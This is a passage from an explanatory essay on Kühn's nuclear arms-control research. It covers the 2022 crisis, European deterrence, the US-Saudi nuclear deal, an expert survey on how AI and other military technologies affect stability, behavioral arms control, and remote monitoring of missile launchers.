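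In an earlier essay, *The Fall Crisis of 2022*, Kühn (2025) asked why Russia had not launched a nuclear attack and compared three families of theories. Rationalist theories assume that leaders weigh costs and benefits. The best known is deterrence, according to which Russia held back because it feared retaliation. Normative theories explain the restraint by moral limits, above all an international taboo on using nuclear weapons. Institutionalist theories explain it by the rules and organisations that states have created.

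Public events that autumn offer some support for each. In September the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, warned Russia of "catastrophic consequences", which fits deterrence. In November the G20 governments, including Russia's, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". That fits the taboo, although Russia may have feared losing the goodwill of China and India. The institutional explanation looks weaker. Russia had promised in 1994 not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but it had already broken its promise in the same document to respect Ukraine's borders.

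The retreat from Kherson is harder to interpret. Russia declared the city its own territory in September and gave it up in November without using nuclear weapons. Perhaps American warnings worked, or perhaps the threat to defend annexed land by every means was never serious.

Kühn concludes that, without verifiable evidence, all the major theories explain the events to some degree, and that deterrence and the taboo stand out. This conclusion is modest but probably right for a single case in which nearly every theory predicts the same outcome. He therefore proposes a model that includes several causes and focuses on preventing nuclear use in future crises. Governments can act on such a model without knowing which cause mattered most, for instance by warning an attacker privately while persuading its partners to object in public. The model's weakness is that governments cannot tell which of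 these measures they could safely leave out.

In 2026 Philipp Fischer and Kühn published *The Fall Crisis: A Timeline of Events*. Exact dates could help distinguish between the explanations. If Russian threats eased after an American warning but before other governments spoke up, deterrence would look more important. The reverse order would favour the nuclear taboo or diplomatic pressure. Better evidence would probably have to come from Russian archives or officials.

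### A European deterrent

By 2024 Kühn no longer described the German debate as the work of a few elites. According to IFSH's *Germany Debates Nuclear Weapons, Again. But Now it's Different*, he saw four changes: Europe had become less secure, leading politicians had joined in, nuclear disarmament had disappeared from the public debate, and the tone had become more bitter. The disappearance of disarmament from the debate was a setback for the proposal he had made in 2020.

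Kühn then contributed to two discussion forums in the journal *Survival*. He wrote *Towards a European Nuclear Deterrent* (2024) with Héloïse Fayet and Andrew Futter. For *European Nuclear Deterrence and Donald Trump* (2025), the three were joined by Paul van Hooft, Kristin Ven Bruusgaard and Łukasz Kulesa, who ten years earlier had criticised Kühn's plan for NATO's Russia policy. Later in 2025 Kühn wrote *Is Europe Moving to an Independent Nuclear Deterrent?* for *Arms Control Today*. That year he and Michal Onderco also wrote that European nuclear policy lacked an "architect", someone to design the whole.

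*The Bear With The Bomb* (Loss and Westgaard, 2026) notes that Russia moved some nuclear warheads to Belarus in May 2026. In July, NATO was working on plans to expand its nuclear deterrence, and n-tv's *Rutte* (2026) raised the possibility that American bombs had already returned to Lakenheath, an air base in England. A withdrawal of the kind Kühn proposed in 2020 now looks very unlikely.

His 2026 article in the journal *Global Policy*, *The Unintended Consequences of German Deterrence*, is about deterrence by Germany itself. French officials fear one such consequence, that the conventional weapons Germany is buying to hit targets far behind the front could escalate a war with Russia, according to hartpunkt's *Europäische Deep-Strike-Fähigkeiten und die Frage der nuklearen Eskalation* (2026). This concern complicates the advice Kühn and Volpe gave in 2017, when they presented stronger conventional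 forces as the safer alternative to nuclear ones.

The main change in his view is that he now takes the debate more seriously and is more critical of the status quo. In 2017 he called German nuclear plans "dangerous nuclear fantasies" and expected them to fade if American policy became steadier. Trump's return to office in 2025 made that much less likely. Russia could still attack an unfinished German nuclear programme, and it is still unclear who would control a French-led deterrent.

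### The US-Saudi nuclear deal

Kühn has been more consistent on non-proliferation. On 22 July 2026 the United States announced that it would help Saudi Arabia set up a civilian nuclear programme. The agreement would make uranium enrichment possible there, according to *Atomdeal zwischen USA und Saudi-Arabien* (El-Gawhary, 2026). The next day, in an interview with Güler for the Berlin newspaper taz, *Atomwaffenforscher zum US-Deal* (2026), Kühn said that very little was known about the terms so far, beyond a plan for the American company Westinghouse to build reactors. He nevertheless warned that the deal would be devastating for the whole region and would undermine controls on nuclear weapons.

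He also said that it would give Iran more arguments, presumably because Washington would be allowing a rival of Iran what it wants to deny Tehran. In 2017, he and Volpe wrote that a country without a thriving nuclear power industry has few legitimate reasons to build its own enrichment plants, and used Iran as their example. Saudi Arabia has no nuclear power stations yet. The deal was already in doubt when the interview appeared. That afternoon, taz's *Abkommen zwischen USA und Saudi-Arabien* (2026) reported that Trump now wanted Riyadh to normalise its relations with Israel first.

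## What has his work found about AI and other new military technologies?

In 2021 Kühn and two colleagues surveyed experts on new military technologies, and on average the experts expected more harm than good. They thought AI in weapons, cyber operations and information warfare would encourage nuclear build-ups, make crises more dangerous and weaken the protection of civilians. They were more hopeful about AI that helps commanders understand a situation. Kühn has argued that governments can still regulate such technologies. Since 2023 he has put more hope in informal rules about what armed forces do than in new treaties.

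### The survey

For *Negative Multiplicity* (2022), Favaro, Renic and Kühn asked 30 experts how twelve technologies would affect international security up to 2040. The Foreign Office grant to IFSH paid for the study.

The study measures arms race stability, which means that states have no incentive to increase the quantity or quality of their nuclear forces. It also measures crisis stability, which means that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. A government might have such an incentive if it feared that an enemy strike was about to destroy its weapons or cut it off from them. The third measure is humanitarian principles, the legal and moral limits on the use of force, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

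Earlier research had mostly examined one technology or one kind of effect. The team wanted to study the effects together because they can conflict. For instance, a more precise weapon may spare civilians but also make leaders more willing to start a fight.

The experts answered 54 questions on each technology they assessed. Fifteen were about how mature it was in the United States, Russia and China, how mature it would be in 2030 and 2040, and what was driving or delaying it. The other 39 were about its effects, which the experts scored from zero ("to no extent") to five ("to a very high extent") and could explain in comments. Most of these questions came in pairs, such as how far a technology would give leaders more time to decide in a crisis and how far it would give them less. The team then discussed the first results with the experts in four small groups.

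| Technology | Arms race stability | Crisis stability | Humanitarian principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for C4ISR (command, communications and intelligence) | Strengthens | Strengthens | Weakens |
| AI for weapons | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| AI for cyber operations | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| AI for information warfare | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Quantum technology for protecting and breaking into systems | Weakens | Strengthens | Weakens |
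| Quantum technology for C4ISR | Weakens | Strengthens | Strengthens |
| Anti-satellite weapons | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Hypersonic weapons | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Physical enhancement of soldiers | Weakens | Strengthens | Weakens |
| Cognitive enhancement of soldiers | Weakens | Strengthens | Weakens |
| Synthetic biology | Weakens | Strengthens | Weakens |

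Six technologies weaken all three measures, and none is harmless. The team uses the term "negative multiplicity" for this combination of many effects, most of them negative and some similar.

Anti-satellite weapons ranked worst overall. Satellites warn governments of missile launches and carry orders to nuclear forces, so an attack on them in a crisis could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Such an attack could also disrupt civilian services such as online banking and navigation. The experts worried that hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, could destroy command posts deep inside a country. The defender might also be unable to tell where such a weapon was heading or whether it carried a nuclear warhead.

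The table gives the direction of each effect but not its size, which makes some entries look odd. Synthetic biology, for example, "strengthens" crisis stability, though it is hard to see how engineered pathogens would calm a nuclear crisis. This is probably because most of the crisis questions were about information, decision time and nuclear command, which synthetic biology barely affects, so a small difference between two low scores would decide the entry. On humanitarian principles, the experts rated synthetic biology the worst of all the technologies by a wide margin, since nobody can make a contagious disease spare civilians.

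### What the experts said about AI

The military term C4ISR stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. AI can sort the data from many sensors, give early warning of an attack and suggest courses of action. The experts thought a clearer picture would make each side less likely to misread the other and escalate by mistake. AI could also improve the monitoring of arms control agreements and help American allies identify who was behind an attack.

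The experts' comments were more cautious than the two "strengthens" entries in the table. They said Russia and China would try to catch up with the United States, which would intensify competition. One expert thought governments might lose interest in arms control if they could learn more about an adversary from AI than from cooperation. In a crisis, operators might accept a machine's conclusions uncritically (automation bias), and faster analysis could leave leaders less time to think. The experts said the effect on crises would depend largely on who had the technology and whether it worked as promised.

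Better information could also help a commander tell civilians from fighters, but a badly trained or biased system could get civilians killed. It might then be unclear who was responsible, and negligent commanders could blame the machine. This technology had the most evenly balanced scores of the twelve, so its favourable entries are not a strong endorsement.

The case against AI in weapons was clearer. Several experts feared that drone swarms and long-range munitions could help an attacker destroy an enemy's nuclear forces or kill its leaders. Others thought the same weapons could help American allies deter larger Russian or Chinese forces. The main dangers to civilians were poor targeting data, bias against certain ethnic groups and the loss of human control. Armed forces that risked fewer of their own soldiers might also go to war more easily. Some experts doubted that the weapons would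 perform as well as their advocates expected, but those expectations were enough to drive spending.

In cyber operations, AI could find weaknesses in nuclear command systems before an enemy did. The experts considered AI more likely to intensify covert competition and corrupt information during a crisis. Military and civilian networks are so closely connected that an attack on a military network could spread to hospitals or power grids.

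On information warfare, the experts thought a fake video of a president ordering a nuclear strike was unlikely to work because several checks would have to fail. They worried more about a long campaign that divided a government's security staff over which information to believe, or a burst of false reports just before an attack. Disinformation could also damage arms control, since even an unfounded suspicion that someone had faked the monitoring data might stop governments from trusting it.

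### The five clusters

The team had about 8,000 scores and used an algorithm called k-means clustering to group technologies with similar scores. The researchers choose the number of groups, and the algorithm places that many centres at random among the data. It assigns each technology to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

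The technologies fell into five clusters. The most worrying one combined AI for information warfare with anti-satellite, hypersonic and directed-energy weapons. The other four were the remaining three uses of AI, the two quantum technologies, the two kinds of human enhancement, and synthetic biology by itself. Favaro and colleagues concluded that technologies with little in common technically can have similar effects, so governments should not regulate them one at a time.

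The clusters are only modest evidence for this. Before the survey, the team had sorted the technologies into four categories: AI; quantum technology; projectiles, propulsions and platforms; and biotechnology and human enhancement. The algorithm mostly reproduced these categories, except that it grouped AI for information warfare with the weapons and separated synthetic biology from human enhancement. It also had only twelve technologies to sort, using 48 scores for each, and patterns can arise by chance with so few cases. The team tested for this and considered the clusters meaningful, but acknowledged that choosing the number of clusters took trial and error.

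The advice against regulating technologies one at a time has better support in the experts' comments. A satellite, for example, is vulnerable to a missile, a laser or a cyberattack, and a ban on one would leave it exposed to the others.

### How far to trust the forecast

The team found the experts through its own professional networks, and all came from Western Europe and North America. Each was expected to assess at least five of the twelve technologies. If they answered every question about those they assessed, the 8,000 scores mean that, on average, only about 14 of the 30 experts assessed each technology.

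Favaro and colleagues admit that the experts often treated a stronger United States as good for stability and a stronger China or Russia as bad for it. Chinese or Russian experts might have reversed some of the entries, especially the favourable ones for C4ISR. Another weakness is that the questions on arms races covered military advantage, American spending and the health of existing treaties, but did not directly address whether a government would build more or better nuclear weapons.

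Most of the stability questions dealt with two pairs of countries, the United States with Russia and the United States with China. The team chose these pairs because it expected the three countries to have the most influence on world security. This leaves out India and Pakistan and makes three-way effects hard to see, such as an American build-up against Russia that also alarms China. In the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), Harold Trinkunas of Stanford University explains that deterrence assumptions from the two-sided Cold War no longer hold, because more states have nuclear weapons and AI, cyber and hypersonic technologies are more widely available.

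The experts answered between September and November 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and a year before ChatGPT appeared. They expected the United States, Russia and China to develop all twelve technologies at a fairly even pace and have them ready for use by 2040. They were least sure about Russia, and the team later noted that sanctions could slow it down. The team also suspected that naming 2040 in the questions had encouraged the experts to expect everything to be ready by then.

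The forecasts about AI deserve the least confidence. The study cites research showing that long-range military forecasts are less accurate for information technology than for physical technology, and that experts have predicted progress in AI no better than laypeople. The team presents the results as a record of what experts believed, not as "objective reality". The experts' explanations of how a technology could cause harm have therefore held up better than the dates they predicted.

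Later assessments share the concern but are more selective. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) write that new technologies and their spread call into question strategic stability, which they define as a situation in which rivals deter each other and have no rational reason to escalate to nuclear use. *Deterring or Spiralling?*, a Dutch think tank report by Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, finds that alarmist accounts often exaggerate the risks of new technologies in general, but it identifies real dangers in particular cases, such as technologies that undermine a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

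Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, argues that some new technologies may improve defences or ease the security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself frightens others into arming. These benefits are more likely if arms control limits the qualities of weapons and not just their numbers. The survey's paired questions allowed for such benefits but largely covered the technologies as they would develop without new limits, so the survey's pessimistic averages are compatible with Nelson's argument.

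### Is it too late to regulate?

In his October 2019 interview, Kühn said that he did not like the "hype" around new technology. He said that AI had stagnated for decades and that hypersonic glide vehicles might only fill a niche in military planning. Two years later, the experts in his survey took hypersonic weapons more seriously, though the team thought that hype might partly explain this too.

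Kühn's main point in *Can We Still Regulate Emerging Technologies?* (2019), an essay for the Russian Valdai Club, was that policymakers were wrong to think they had run out of time. He accepted that rules would probably lag behind technology, but said they always had. States took almost 25 years to agree on global rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement to restrict missile exports, came more than 40 years after the first long-range rockets.

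These examples show that late regulation is possible, but a dangerous crisis can happen before it arrives. Kühn noted that the superpowers agreed on rules only after the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. By 2022 he was more worried about time, and according to the survey report, the window for setting limits in advance "could soon close".

He also rejected the idea that new technology was destroying the existing treaties. He argued that governments had always disagreed about new weapons, and that those that wanted arms control had used technical working groups to update the rules. Many of them no longer wanted it. He was most worried that the United States, which had led international regulation since 1945, was withdrawing from it.

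He thought the old strategic concepts needed revision. A government can signal resolve by stationing bombers near a border, but it can't signal resolve with a secret cyber weapon without a serious risk of unintended escalation. And if robots fight robots and nobody is hurt, it is unclear which attack would count as an escalation.

He advised the European Union to fund research on new technologies so that Europe could catch up with the United States and China, and to involve industry early in export controls. He acknowledged that the EU would find it difficult to restrict technologies it also wanted to profit from.

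The special issue he and Heather Williams edited in 2025 contains case studies and new data on these questions. According to IFSH's *Governing the Impact of Emerging Technologies*, the contributors found that success depends on the actors involved, the timing of regulation and the nature of the technology. This finding is too general to guide a government's decisions, but it is a reason not to rely on a single model such as the missile regime.

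### Rules for behaviour, and AI in nuclear command

In *A New Approach to Arms Control* (2023), Kühn and Williams wrote that traditional arms control had broken down. Their alternative, "behavioral arms control", would restrict actions that could lead to escalation instead of limiting the number of weapons. In 2024 they applied it to the United States and China. China rejects limits on its much smaller nuclear arsenal, and deep divisions in the US Congress make treaties very hard to ratify. Kühn and Williams also doubted that classical arms control could work for AI, which has both civilian and military uses.

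Kühn and Williams want the United States and China to set the rules informally, through coordinated promises. Washington and Moscow did this at the end of the Cold War, when each announced cuts to its short-range nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. Kühn and Williams suggest that the United States and China discourage attacks on early-warning satellites, cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and attacks on essential civilian services such as hospitals. They also suggest that the two countries notify each other before missile launches, as China and Russia already do.

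This proposal contains Kühn's clearest statement on AI and nuclear weapons. He and Williams wrote that armed forces may build AI into nuclear command to react faster and perhaps more reliably, but that this could unintentionally make nuclear use more likely. They wanted the United States and China to give high priority to ensuring that nobody came to think it acceptable to delegate certain nuclear decisions to powerful AI systems without human oversight.

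This is much narrower than a ban on AI in nuclear systems, and it would permit defensive uses such as finding weak points in a network. But "oversight" may achieve little if the officer in charge has two minutes to decide and trusts the machine, the automation bias that the experts warned about in 2021. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because neither country is likely to let the other inspect its nuclear command software.

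These proposals concern military uses of AI, not alignment, which is the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. None of the books and journal articles that IFSH lists for Kühn has alignment in its title.

Behavioral arms control fits the survey's findings well. For example, a promise not to attack nuclear command systems would cover missiles, lasers and computer code, so governments would not have to negotiate about each technology separately. It would also cover weapons that nobody has invented yet.

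The difficulty is deciding which behaviour is "responsible". Kühn and Williams recognise that the United States and its allies have led most of the recent initiatives, and that informal rules tend to favour powerful states. They hope that countries such as India and Brazil can use their support as leverage to influence the rules. China objects that crisis prevention should come before crisis management, by which it means that the US Navy should stay out of the waters around China. Rules for safe encounters at sea would not address this objection. Kühn and Williams also warned that Donald Trump's re-election could fundamentally change American policy.

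### Monitoring missiles from a distance

Informal promises are easier to believe if each side can check them. In 2023, Kühn, Moritz Kütt and Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, proposed remote monitoring that would let each side check promises about missiles without sending inspectors to military bases. They meant it for a possible agreement to keep medium-range missiles out of parts of Europe after the end of the INF Treaty.

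Each missile launcher would carry an "active tag", a sealed device that transmits its location. The owner would choose where to attach it, and inspectors from the other side would watch. The tag might then report only whether the launcher was inside or outside an agreed area, for example west of the Ural Mountains. Precision of a few kilometres would be enough. The tag could use satellite navigation, although an opponent can fake those signals. Alternatively, other satellites could work out the tag's position from a signal it sent.

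Any system for tracking Russia's missiles has to balance two dangers. If the missiles disappear from view in a crisis, NATO may suspect an attack, but if NATO knows exactly where they are, it can destroy them. The inside-or-outside signal is one solution. Another is to transmit locations after a delay of some hours, which would protect the missiles and give diplomats time to deal with a faulty tag or an accidental violation. But the delay could also help a government that was planning to strike first.

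A more basic problem is that tags on declared launchers can't reveal undeclared missiles, such as the one Russia allegedly developed in secret under the INF Treaty. The authors say that tags would ideally supplement regular inspections, but where mistrust rules inspections out, intelligence services would still have to look for hidden missiles.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes a different way to verify limits on long-range nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia would keep New START's limits and periodically expose their weapons so that the other side's satellites could count them. Satellites might also spot undeclared weapons, but they cannot follow a mobile launcher continuously as a tag could.
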